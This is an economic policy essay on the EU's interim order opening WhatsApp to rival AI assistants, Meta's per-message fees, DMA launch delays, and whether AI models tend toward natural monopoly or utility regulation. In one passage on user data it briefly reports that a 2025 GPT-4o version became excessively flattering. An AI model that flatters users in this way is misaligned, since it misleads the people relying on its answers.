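Several products have reached Europe months after the United States. Meta launched Threads, its rival to Twitter, in America in July 2023 and in the EU that December, and its executives blamed the delay on uncertainty about new European laws. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back a set of AI features called Apple Intelligence because of the Act. European iPhone users got them in the spring of 2025, about five months after Americans. Google's AI Overviews reached Europe about ten months after the United States.

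The FCC required AT&T to ask permission before it launched voice mail. The Act has no such requirement, but a company that faces a large fine under rules it finds unclear has a reason to delay a launch. The access duty gives Apple another reason, because a new feature brings in less money in Europe if Apple must share it with competitors there at launch. Since Apple develops features for the whole world, the rule probably affects whether it releases them in Europe more than whether it invents them.

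Hausman's method for voice mail can be used to estimate roughly what the delay of Threads cost Europeans. The cost is how much more they would have gained from Threads than from the best alternative they had in the meantime. If 50 million people would each have gained an extra €1 a month, the five-month delay cost them €250 million. If the average gain would have been only 10 cents a month, because most of them were nearly as happy with Twitter or Instagram, it cost them €25 million. Both figures are far below Hausman's estimates for voice mail.

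The explanations for these delays come mostly from the companies, which know their own reasons but also want weaker rules. Holding back a popular feature puts pressure on the Commission. Other laws, translation and testing can also slow a launch. The main remedy for unclear rules is a six-month procedure in which the Commission specifies what a gatekeeper must do. A gatekeeper can request this, but as of April 2026 none had.

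Lamb gives a much larger figure, €213 billion, for the economic activity in the EU linked to Meta's personalized advertising in 2024. This is not an estimate of what Europe would lose under the Act, because companies would still make many of those sales through less personalized advertisements or in other ways.

### The 2026 review and AI

The Commission concluded in April 2026 that the Act did not need amending and named AI and cloud computing as priorities. The Act does not list AI models or chatbots as kinds of service it covers, but the Commission can still regulate them when a gatekeeper builds them into a covered service, such as Google Search. For example, Microsoft now lets people assign the Copilot key on Windows keyboards to another company's assistant.

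Two proceedings against Google, both opened in January 2026, go further. In one, the Commission plans to specify how Google must give rival AI assistants the same access to Android phones that its own Gemini has. The other concerns Google's search data, which the Commission may also make available to chatbots that search the web. Both cover products where Google's position is much better established than it is with Gemini, and neither would require Google to open Gemini itself to competitors.

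Some companies and groups that the Commission consulted wanted it to add AI models to the Act, and a few wanted it to make gatekeepers hand over model parameters or users' chat histories. Gatekeepers and their allies replied that competition in AI was strong and that new rules would be premature. A service normally has to stay above the Act's thresholds for three years before the Act applies to it, which some respondents thought was too slow for AI. The Commission can act sooner if it expects a company to become entrenched, but it has never used this power. In such cases it can impose only some of the duties.

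The Commission is also considering whether some chatbots already count as virtual assistants, which the Act covers, and whether the Act should also cover Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, since many AI companies depend on them. The Act requires Meta to connect WhatsApp with other messaging services but not with AI assistants, so the Commission had to use antitrust law when Meta barred rival assistants from WhatsApp.

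## The European order to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants

AI companies reached WhatsApp users through the same interface that airlines and shops use to connect their computers to WhatsApp. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. Luzia, a small assistant, joined in April 2023, and Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Perplexity followed over the next two years, according to Schrepel's *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (2026). People could message an assistant as they would a friend. More than 50 million had used ChatGPT this way, according to WABetaInfo's *Europe orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI assistants for free* (2026).

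### From a ban to a fee to free access

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar general-purpose AI assistants from the interface. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from January 15, 2026, to assistants already on WhatsApp. A bank could still use AI to answer its customers, but a company whose product was the assistant itself had to leave. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, was then the only general-purpose assistant on WhatsApp.

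Italy's competition authority had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It widened the case to cover the new terms and imposed interim measures, as escadas recounts in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance*. Meta then let rival assistants serve Italian users, but from February 16 it charged the assistants' providers €0.0572 per reply, according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

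The European Commission had opened its own investigation in December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It sent Meta formal objections on February 9. On March 4 Meta replaced the ban there with a fee as well, of €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the user's country.

In April the Commission warned Meta that the fee appeared to have the same effect as the ban and that the Commission intended to order free access. It also extended its investigation to Italy, according to the European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026). Meta stopped charging on May 13, offering a free month while the two sides discussed a settlement. On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that had applied before October 15, 2025, including free replies. The order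 lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first.

Lawyers call such an order an interim measure. The Commission can impose one if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and waiting for a final decision risks serious and irreparable harm. This order was the second under the current rules, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. If Meta disobeys, it faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily revenue, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026).

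### Whether rivals needed WhatsApp

The Commission published its full decision in October 2026. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access.

Meta had argued that AI companies could reach people through app stores, websites and partnerships. That argument might have won under the usual European test, which dates from 1998 and required a dominant company to share its infrastructure only if rivals could not do without it. American courts applied a similar condition in MCI's case against AT&T. But in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps in cars, the EU's highest court dropped the European condition for infrastructure that a company had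 built for others to use. The Commission applied the new rule to WhatsApp's business interface. Schrepel examined 676 Commission decisions and found no other that cites the Android Auto ruling.

The Commission therefore only had to show that shutting out rivals could harm competition. It found that WhatsApp had probably dominated consumer messaging in the area since at least January 2023, and that small companies could still challenge large ones in the market for assistants.

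ChatGPT depends on WhatsApp much less than MCI depended on the Bell companies' local lines. The technology writer John Gruber (2025) tried ChatGPT on WhatsApp and called it "pointless" because it was slower than ChatGPT's own app and used an older model. His readers pointed out exceptions, such as flights where only messaging is free and countries where phone companies don't count WhatsApp toward data limits. A little-known assistant has more to gain from being on WhatsApp than ChatGPT does, since people can try it there without installing anything. The order's immediate benefit to most Europeans is probably a small convenience, so the case for it depends mainly on whether it keeps more assistants in business.

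Meta argued on technical grounds that it had not built its systems for this kind of use, according to ContentGrip's *Meta starts charging for WhatsApp AI bots in Italy*. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, answered that the order required no new engineering, only a return to what Meta had been doing until January. That earlier practice is good evidence that Meta could carry the traffic it already had, but not that it could carry any amount for three years. Even so, heavy traffic is a poor reason to ban every assistant except Meta's own, because Meta could charge for messages or limit their number instead.

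### What the fee cost a rival

Meta charged for each message an assistant sent, so an answer split into three messages cost three times as much as an answer in one. Messages from users were free. The table shows what one user would have cost a rival over 30 days.

| Use | Cheapest country (€0.0490) | Italy (€0.0572) | Most expensive country (€0.1323) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply a day | €1.47 | €1.72 | €3.97 |
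| Ten replies a day | €14.70 | €17.16 | €39.69 |
| Ten answers a day, three messages each | €44.10 | €51.48 | €119.07 |

A rival also has to pay to run its model. Most people use chatbots without paying, and €17 a month is more than Facebook earned in advertising from the average user in the United States and Canada in 2022. Ribera called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). She gave no calculation, but the figures support her, at least for a free assistant that people use every day. A company could have afforded the fee for people who asked a question or two a week.

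The fee was also far above what Meta charges other businesses. In Brazil, where regulators also objected to the ban, AI companies pay $0.0625 per reply, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil* (2026). Ordinary businesses there pay $0.0068 to have a reply delivered, about a ninth as much (Meta, 2026). Meta also sells businesses an AI agent that answers their customers for about 4 to 5 cents a message including delivery, which is less than rival AI companies in Brazil pay for delivery alone.

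### Three possible prices

Suppose an assistant's user wants up to 300 replies a month on WhatsApp. The most valuable reply is worth 5 cents more there than in the assistant's own app, counting the value to both the user and the assistant's maker. This extra value shrinks slightly with each further reply, reaching zero at the 300th. Each reply costs Meta half a cent to deliver. These numbers are made up, and 5 cents is probably high given Gruber's experience.

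| Price per reply | Replies a month | Gain to user and assistant's maker | Meta's profit | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 300 | €7.50 | −€1.50 | €6.00 |
| Cost (0.5 cents) | 270 | €6.08 | 0 | €6.08 |
| Most profitable price (2.75 cents) | 135 | €1.52 | €3.04 | €4.56 |
| Meta's Italian fee (5.72 cents) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A price equal to cost is best for static efficiency, but a price of zero is almost as good because delivery costs so little. The few extra replies that people request when the price is zero waste less than 8 cents a month in total. Charging zero instead of cost mostly moves money from Meta to users and AI companies. The AI companies would keep some of it, though competition would push them to pass it on to users through better free versions.

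In this example, no reply is worth more than 5 cents, so nobody uses the service at Meta's fee of 5.72 cents. A company that cared only about income from deliveries would have charged 2.75 cents. A fee that drives every customer away makes sense only if the company gains something from their absence, such as more users for its own assistant. But this argument depends on the 5-cent maximum. If some replies were worth 20 cents, a fee of 5.72 cents could be an ordinary attempt to earn money from the most valuable uses.

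Free access gives Meta little reason to improve the service for assistants, because it loses money on every additional reply. Meta is unlikely to let the whole interface decay, since it earns money from other businesses that use it and has to keep WhatsApp working for everyone else. But it could leave out features that only assistants need or make assistants hard to find, much as Apple's extra installation steps discouraged people from using rival app stores. A price equal to cost would remove the loss, but only a price above cost would give Meta much reason to attract more assistants.

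The Commission gave little weight to such concerns. It found that Meta "has already made the business and investment decision to grant access" and, having opened the interface voluntarily, could not argue that access would weaken its incentives to invest. This is reasonable for money Meta has already spent, but less convincing for companies still deciding whether to open their own services. If opening a service for free means losing the right to charge later, some companies will charge from the start or keep it closed. Investors in utilities have a similar worry about later price cuts.

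Free access to WhatsApp gives rivals less reason to build their own route to users. Critics made the same complaint about the 1996 Act's rules for leasing telephone networks, but the danger is smaller here. An AI company uses WhatsApp only to reach users and still has to build the assistant, while a telephone company that leased everything had little of its own to improve. ChatGPT already has its own app. A smaller company that relies entirely on WhatsApp could lose its users when the order ends, so it would be wise to move them to an app before then. Meta's fee would have given rivals the strongest reason to find another route, but some might have gone out of business before finding one.

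### The difficulty of finding the right price

A price equal to cost looks best in the table, but to set it the regulator has to know the cost, and Meta's published prices are a poor guide. In October 2025, Meta charged about 6 cents to deliver a routine notice, such as an order confirmation, to a customer in Germany and about 1 cent in India, according to edna's *WhatsApp Business API*. The cost of sending a short text over the internet is unlikely to differ that much. Meta says it aligns its rates with industry standards, which suggests the rates reflect what businesses pay for alternatives such as text messages.

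The Commission could instead require equal treatment, with assistants paying whatever other businesses pay. When it issued the order, this would also have made ordinary replies free, because Meta had not charged any business for them since November 2024. On October 1, 2026, Meta began charging the same rates for these replies as for routine notices, with the first 1,000 replies each month free for each business phone number, according to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

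Under equal treatment, 300 replies would now cost an assistant about $2 in Brazil, compared with $18.75 at the special fee. In Germany, the same replies would cost about $18 if the rate is still about 6 cents, and many assistants would probably stay off WhatsApp. The allowance would hardly help, since four users receiving that many replies would exhaust it. A nondiscrimination rule therefore helps rivals only where the price for everyone is low.

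Schrepel compared the order with 72 other European cases about access to a dominant company's facilities, going back to 1974. He found that the Commission had never before set a price of zero in an order against abuse of a dominant position. The decision doesn't specify what fee would be lawful, so Meta will have to guess unless the main investigation settles it. The Commission has begun to deal with such questions under the Digital Markets Act, adopting two decisions in July 2026 that cover the price of access to Google's services.

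### Who pays for free access

Meta objected that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the many European companies that pay (Chan 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This was only partly accurate in June, when businesses paid for the advertisements and notices they sent on WhatsApp but could reply to customers for free, as ChatGPT could. The objection has been stronger since October, because a busy hotel now pays for its replies while OpenAI does not.

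Giving OpenAI free access doesn't necessarily raise the price the hotel pays. If a commission set Meta's prices to cover its total costs, as commissions did for telephone companies, a loss on one group of customers would raise the bill for the rest. But Meta sets its own prices, presumably at whatever level earns it the most, and free access for assistants doesn't change what a hotel is willing to pay. Unless the extra traffic makes it more expensive to serve everyone, the loss falls on Meta's shareholders. In the example, 5 million users would cost Meta €90 million a year, less than 0.1% of its 2024 advertising revenue. Meta may lose more if people choose ChatGPT over Meta AI, but that loss would come from competition, not from the cost of delivering messages.

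The Commission could have addressed the point about OpenAI by limiting free access to small companies, but WhatsApp users would then have lost the best-known chatbot. Ribera said that half of the companies that complained were American. She also named Luzia and Poke among the assistants that had used WhatsApp. Interaction, the start-up that makes Poke, told The Irish Times that it was "very happy" with the order (*EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents*, 2026).

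Ribera defended the order mainly by arguing that in fast-moving markets "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted". The American case against Meta supports her, since it took five years to reach a judgment. But TikTok grew into a serious competitor in the meantime, so competition can also recover without a court order. The stronger argument for acting early is that a mistaken order would only make Meta deliver some messages for free, while if the Commission waited, some of the companies Meta excluded might close before a final decision against it.

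### Compliance and appeal

Meta appears to have complied. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), updated on October 15, lists no charge for assistants anywhere in the European Economic Area since May 13. Meta still allows general-purpose assistants only in countries where the law requires it to, which now include Türkiye, where access is free, and Brazil, where the fee remains. Comparing the number and use of assistants in Brazil and Europe would be a fairly direct test of the Commission's claim that the fee works like a ban.

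Meta said on the day of the order that it would appeal. As of early December 2026, there were no reports that it had filed the appeal, and no court had ruled on the order. The main investigation has no legal deadline.

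## Whether the market for AI models resembles social media

In the WhatsApp case, Meta's messaging network was the bottleneck and AI companies wanted access to it. Some economists and legal scholars expect the leading AI models to become bottlenecks themselves, because training one costs so much. Others expect rivals to keep catching up. They disagree about foundation models (large AI models that other firms can adapt to many uses) and the assistants that run on them.

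| Feature | Large social network | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Software, and attracting the first users | Research and training, repeated for each new model |
| Cost of more use | Close to zero | Small, but every request takes computing power |
| Value of other users | High, because friends are there | Almost none directly; their data may improve the model |
| Cost of leaving | Losing touch with people who stay | Losing saved history, settings and connections |
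| Product differences | Large | Similar abilities, with different styles and strengths |
| Who pays | Advertisers | Businesses and subscribers, and lately advertisers |

### The case for natural monopoly

Narechania (2022) argued in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* that training a system is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query keeps falling as the system answers more of them. He added that the first company in a market gets fresh data from its customers before any competitor does, and can use it to improve its product, which attracts more customers and brings in more data. But he conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and an electric grid, so competition between software companies wastes less than competition between electric utilities.

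Vipra and Korinek (2023) applied similar reasoning to chatbots in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost more than $100 million to train, was well ahead of all other models. They expected the market for the most capable models to tend toward natural monopoly, with intense competition among less capable models.

The lead did not last. By the time Korinek and Vipra revised their paper as *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), 16 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. They now described the competition as fierce, but they still saw a danger because spending on computing power for the leading models had been roughly tripling every year. Such growth reduces the number of companies that a market of a given size can support. The market was growing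 too, and they could not tell whether it would grow faster than the spending.

In the worked example of a utility, a network cost 1,200 and only one firm could survive. If ten times as many people wanted the service, six firms could each cover that cost. If the cost of a network also tripled, three firms could survive, and if it rose tenfold instead, only one could. The formal definition of natural monopoly doesn't help much here, because a single firm would still have the lowest total cost in every case, and the number of firms that can survive matters more to users.

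### How cheaply rivals can follow

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that training costs are small compared with the market. They estimate that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train, while OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. They add that a factory with high fixed costs eventually reaches capacity, after which a second company may be able to expand as cheaply as the first. This applies to AI more than to most software, because an AI company needs more chips to answer more questions.

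*Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?* similarly points out that AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile each paid for a national mobile network, although the networks overlap. Lawrence wrote the paper when he was policy director of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

But $1 billion is too low for the fixed cost. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that AI companies lose a lot of money but attribute the losses mainly to research and growth. A company that stopped research would fall behind within months, so research is part of the cost of staying in the market. Their estimate that running the models costs about $5 billion is out of date. It relies on a July 2024 report, while their count of 900 million ChatGPT users comes from February 2026.

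Their main argument is that a company can match the leader cheaply if it waits about six months. One reason is that better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, the cost is still about 59% of what the leader paid after six months, and takes two years to fall to an eighth. Their stronger reason is that each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last, so a slightly worse model can be much cheaper. If ten times the computing power reduces errors by a tenth, a company that accepts slightly more errors can spend a tenth as much. Followers can also avoid the leader's failed experiments and train on its model's answers.

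Goldstein and Salib's best-known example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported in late 2024 that it had trained its V3 model for just over $5 million. V3 was much better than GPT-4. The $5 million covers one training run but not the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib concede this in a footnote, but answer that OpenAI had such costs too and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did. This is true for a company that wants to match V3, but one that wants to match next year's models has to do new research or copy someone else's.

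Goldstein and Salib also write that DeepSeek overtook GPT-4 in a year, but it took 21 months. A better comparison is with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. In SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, DeepSeek's V3 reached a combined score of 94.1 that December, against 95.5 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek therefore nearly matched a leading model in about seven months, which supports Goldstein and Salib's argument even though their own figures overstate it.

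### The lag in late 2026

DeepSeek and many other companies that trail the leading AI developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models put more pressure on prices than a rival's closed model would, because other companies can sell access to them.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open-weight model's score on a general index and finds when a proprietary model first reached that score. The research group Epoch AI does something similar with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks only at cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

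| Measure | Source | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, best model (Kimi K3.1 Pro, China) | Raschka | 93 days |
| General index, best American model (Amazon Ergo) | Raschka | 177 days |
| General index, average since January 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed | Mozilla | 4.4 months |
| Cybersecurity | Barry | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
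| Private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |

Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is in the middle of this range. The longer lag on private tests suggests that public scores make open-weight models look somewhat better than they are. Raschka also warns that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

The time followers take to catch up determines how long a leader can charge extra for being ahead. If a leading model costs $1 billion more to develop than a follower's, the company must earn about $330 million a month to recover the difference in three months, or about $110 million a month to recover it in nine. A short lag benefits current users but weakens a company's incentive to fund the next model.

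How much the lag matters also depends on the task. Mozilla found that both open and closed models are good enough for jobs that take a person less than eight hours. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, observes that open-weight models make a task very cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A model from last spring is fine for finding a recipe, but a bank that uses one to look for flaws in its software might lose a great deal, because attackers may be using a newer one.

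Companies behind the leaders could also stop publishing their models. Korinek and Vipra note that Meta gave away its Llama models partly because it had started late and earned its money from advertising. A company that caught up might prefer to charge. Governments could also restrict open-weight models. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning them in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

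### Prices and market shares

AI companies charge businesses by the token, which is a short word or part of a longer one. Goldstein and Salib report that the price of OpenAI's best model fell eightfold in about eight months, from $10 per million input tokens for o3 in January 2025 to $1.25 for GPT-5 in August. But o3 did not go on sale until April, and OpenAI cut its input price to $2 in June. GPT-5's input price was 37.5% lower than that, and its output price was $10 per million tokens, up from $8 for o3. A business that sent 3 million tokens and received 1 million would have paid $14 with o3 after the June cut and $13.75 with GPT-5, which was a better model.

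Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any earlier transformative technology. The newest models have not become steadily cheaper, though. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that prices halved every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market, but followed no clear trend among the most expensive ones. These rates are hard to interpret because Du sorted the models by price, so a model that becomes cheap enough moves to another group.

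In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had a list price of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Kimi, the best open-weight model, cost the same as Sol. Open-weight models therefore don't always undercut closed ones, although other companies could offer Kimi for less once its maker, Moonshot, released the weights in November.

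Competition can quickly bring down even a very high price. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, an early model that worked through problems step by step. DeepSeek then offered a similar model, R1, for 55 cents. By Raschka's measure, R1 was 130 days behind o1. Du takes the price difference as proof that o1's price reflected market power. The difference might also mean that DeepSeek had lower costs or was willing to lose money, but either way OpenAI's customers had a much cheaper alternative.

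Du estimates that OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% between early 2023 and early 2026. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086. This is like going from about two equal companies to about five. The shares are rough because the datasets Du describes cover prices and training, not sales. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated" using a threshold of 2,500 for high concentration, but the American antitrust agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by the newer standard.

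Consumer chatbots look more like social media. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The trade publication PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier. Weekly and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, but Gemini's growth shows that ChatGPT's early lead did not keep out a rival that already had billions of customers. Gemini's growth is weaker evidence that a small company could do the same.

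### What users' data adds

Chatbots have almost no direct network effects, so the remaining question is whether a chatbot with more users learns more from them.

Goldstein and Salib think data from users matters little. Companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires simulated environments and problems whose answers a computer can check, and engineers can build both without users. Too much attention to users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also concludes that competition authorities have exaggerated the importance of data.

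Korinek and Vipra partly agree, since they don't consider user data the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that trailing companies can benefit more from new data than leaders if the value of additional data falls fast enough as a company collects more. Suppose a chatbot gains one point of quality each time its users double. A company with 800 million users would be only three points ahead of one with 100 million. On a social network with eight times as many users, a person could find eight times as many of their friends.

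User data could become more important as AI takes on work that computers can't easily check, such as giving advice or running a project. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could pull ahead by training continuously on user feedback. Makers of open-weight models would find this hard to copy because many people run those models on their own computers or through other companies. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data might matter again but consider the evidence weak.

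### Leaving an assistant

For a business that buys tokens, changing models can be fairly easy. OpenRouter, which resells access to AI models, listed 318 from all the major companies in March 2026. But *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that switching can become harder even as tokens get cheaper. Each company has its own format for connecting a model to outside tools, and a customer's stored work often stays with the company that processed it.

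Personal assistants make it even harder to switch providers, because they remember past conversations and some can act through a user's email, calendar and shopping accounts. If it takes five hours to teach a new assistant one's preferences and reconnect everything, and the user values that time at $20 an hour, a rival that costs $5 a month less would take 20 months to make up the $100. Since the best model changes every few months, many people would not bother. Korinek and Vipra add that flat monthly fees discourage people from subscribing to a second service.

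This problem differs from the one that keeps people on social networks. The students who wished TikTok did not exist stayed because other students were there, and none of them could change that alone. Someone who leaves ChatGPT doesn't need anyone else to leave too, so a rival can win customers one at a time, such as by offering the user in this example $100 of free service. It can also compete for people who have never used an assistant and so have no history to move. As fewer such people remain, saved history will protect the established companies more.

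Differences between products help keep several companies in business. Goldstein and Salib note that some people prefer Claude's personality or the code it writes, while others prefer ChatGPT, and some may pay for both. Their evidence is one user's blog post. Korinek and Vipra cite a November 2024 ranking in which people comparing two models' answers showed no strong preference. They chose the top model over the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. If models are this similar, customers have less reason to pay for a particular one, but there is also less to stop them all from choosing whichever is slightly better or already on their phones.

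### When advertisers pay

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for Americans on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. Advertising makes a chatbot a two-sided platform like Facebook.

The main difference is the cost of each reply. At $10 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token reply costs a cent, so ten replies a day cost about $3 a month. That is about what Facebook earned a month from its average user worldwide in 2022, and about a fifth of what it earned from its average user in the United States and Canada. Advertising at those rates could pay for casual use in rich countries, and for casual use elsewhere if the model were cheaper. It could hardly pay for an assistant that works for hours on a single task, so heavy users will probably keep paying directly.

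Advertising also gives the company a reason to prolong conversations once the ads earn more than a reply costs, just as it led social networks to compete for people's time. With a flat subscription, by contrast, the company saves money when a customer asks fewer questions. A free service is also hard for a newcomer to undercut, as Tirole pointed out about Facebook. In both respects, advertising makes chatbots more like social media, although chatbot users still gain nothing from one another's presence.

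### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra describe how a company with a better AI model can use it to develop the next one faster, and so might pull further ahead each time, an advantage social networks never had. The main evidence they gave in 2024 was that AI wrote more than a quarter of Google's new code.

In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* after examining internal data from Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

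Suppose the leading AI developer is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rivals keep to theirs. After a year, it will have made two years' progress at the old pace, and its rivals will need another 15 months to reach that point. If the rivals also double their pace, they can cover the original three-month gap in six weeks. The size of the lead therefore depends largely on whether rivals can use equally good models for their own research. They can buy access to models the leader has released, but not to those it keeps for itself.

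Open-weight models have not clearly fallen further behind. By Raschka's measure, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. But when models improve twice as fast, the same number of days means a larger difference in ability. These figures also leave out unreleased models, where a growing lead would show up first. AI-assisted research is a better reason than user data to expect one company to pull ahead of the others, but nobody outside the leading companies can yet tell whether that is happening.

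### Chips, cloud, models and assistants

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) describes AI as a stack of layers and finds concentration within and across them. The market's resemblance to social media varies by layer.

Chips are the most concentrated layer. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for graphics processors in data centers. That figure excludes Google's AI chips, called TPUs, which are a different kind of processor. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter. Nvidia benefits from a network effect, because many programmers write for its CUDA software, which makes its chips more useful to other customers. This effect is closer to Katz and Shapiro's example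 of computers than to Facebook.

Stucke and Ezrachi's *Antitrust & AI supply chains* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the leading cloud services. Cloud computing is more like generating electricity than running a social network, since a provider that runs out of capacity has to build more. The main concern is that the three companies also make AI models or invest in others that do. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, which gave it power over a rival.

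Models themselves resemble social media least. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's close behind. Even so, a few model companies could have power over the businesses that build on their models. Lawrence compares them to AT&T, which for years did not let customers attach other companies' equipment to its lines. The FCC began to end this restriction in 1968, and fax machines, answering machines and computer modems followed. Model companies could similarly use their license terms to keep out applications that compete with their own.

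Assistants are the part of the AI market that most resembles social media. They offer free service, rely increasingly on advertising and are becoming harder to leave, and the largest each have over a billion users. A company could face strong competition when it sells its model to businesses and still have considerable power over the people who use its assistant.

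## Proposals to regulate AI models as utilities

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he sees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". The comparison suggests a service that everyone uses and pays for according to how much they use, which is how OpenAI already sells tokens to businesses. It doesn't imply that a public commission should set the price. Others who call AI a utility do want it regulated. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), Matt Huber and Holly Buck proposed requiring reasonable rates and access for large AI systems.

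Sitaraman, who quotes Altman's remark, thinks regulators should first ask which layer of the AI industry needs regulation and then which tool suits it. He points out that American law never had a strict test for what counts as a utility, and the category has included railways, banks and blacksmiths who shod horses. Most utilities sell a service that other businesses need and face limited competition. Foundation models clearly meet the first condition, but economists and lawyers disagree about whether they meet the second. Sitaraman also treats difficulty switching providers as a limit on competition, so an assistant that holds years of someone's history could qualify even if several companies compete to sell assistants.

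The test for what counts as a utility is so loose that calling AI one does little to determine which rules would apply. A price cap, a duty to treat customers equally, a ban on owning both models and applications, and a publicly funded model would each affect users differently.

### What a price cap would count as a cost

Narechania and Sitaraman note that regulators sometimes combine equal-access rules with rate regulation. Goldstein and Salib's figures for OpenAI illustrate what that might mean for an AI company: about $1 billion to train GPT-5, $5 billion a year to run its models, and $13 billion in revenue in 2025.

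If a commission counted only those two costs, it would allow OpenAI $6 billion in revenue, and the average price would fall by 54%. But OpenAI also spends heavily on research and growth, and it loses money overall. The table shows how the cap changes as the commission counts more of that spending, assuming usage stays the same.

| Costs the commission counts | Allowed revenue ($ billion) | Cap compared with the current price |
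|---|---|---|
| Training one model and running it | 6 | 54% lower |
| The same, plus $4 billion of research | 10 | 23% lower |
| The same, plus $7 billion of research | 13 | Equal |
| The same, plus $10 billion of research | 16 | 23% higher |

Once the commission counts all costs, the cap is above the current price and has no effect. The result therefore depends on which costs the commission counts. It also depends on the running cost, and the $5 billion estimate is old. If the true figure were $8 billion, even the strictest cap in the table would cut prices by only 31%.

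One argument for excluding research costs from regulated prices is that someone who uses GPT-5 today gets nothing from research on its successor and may have switched to Claude by the time the successor arrives. But if the commission never lets OpenAI recover its research costs, investors will stop paying for research. The commission could wait until a new model goes on sale and then spread its research cost over the months the model is expected to last. It would still have to decide how many failed experiments to include, and a company that earned a return on all its spending would have the same incentive to overspend that telephone companies had.

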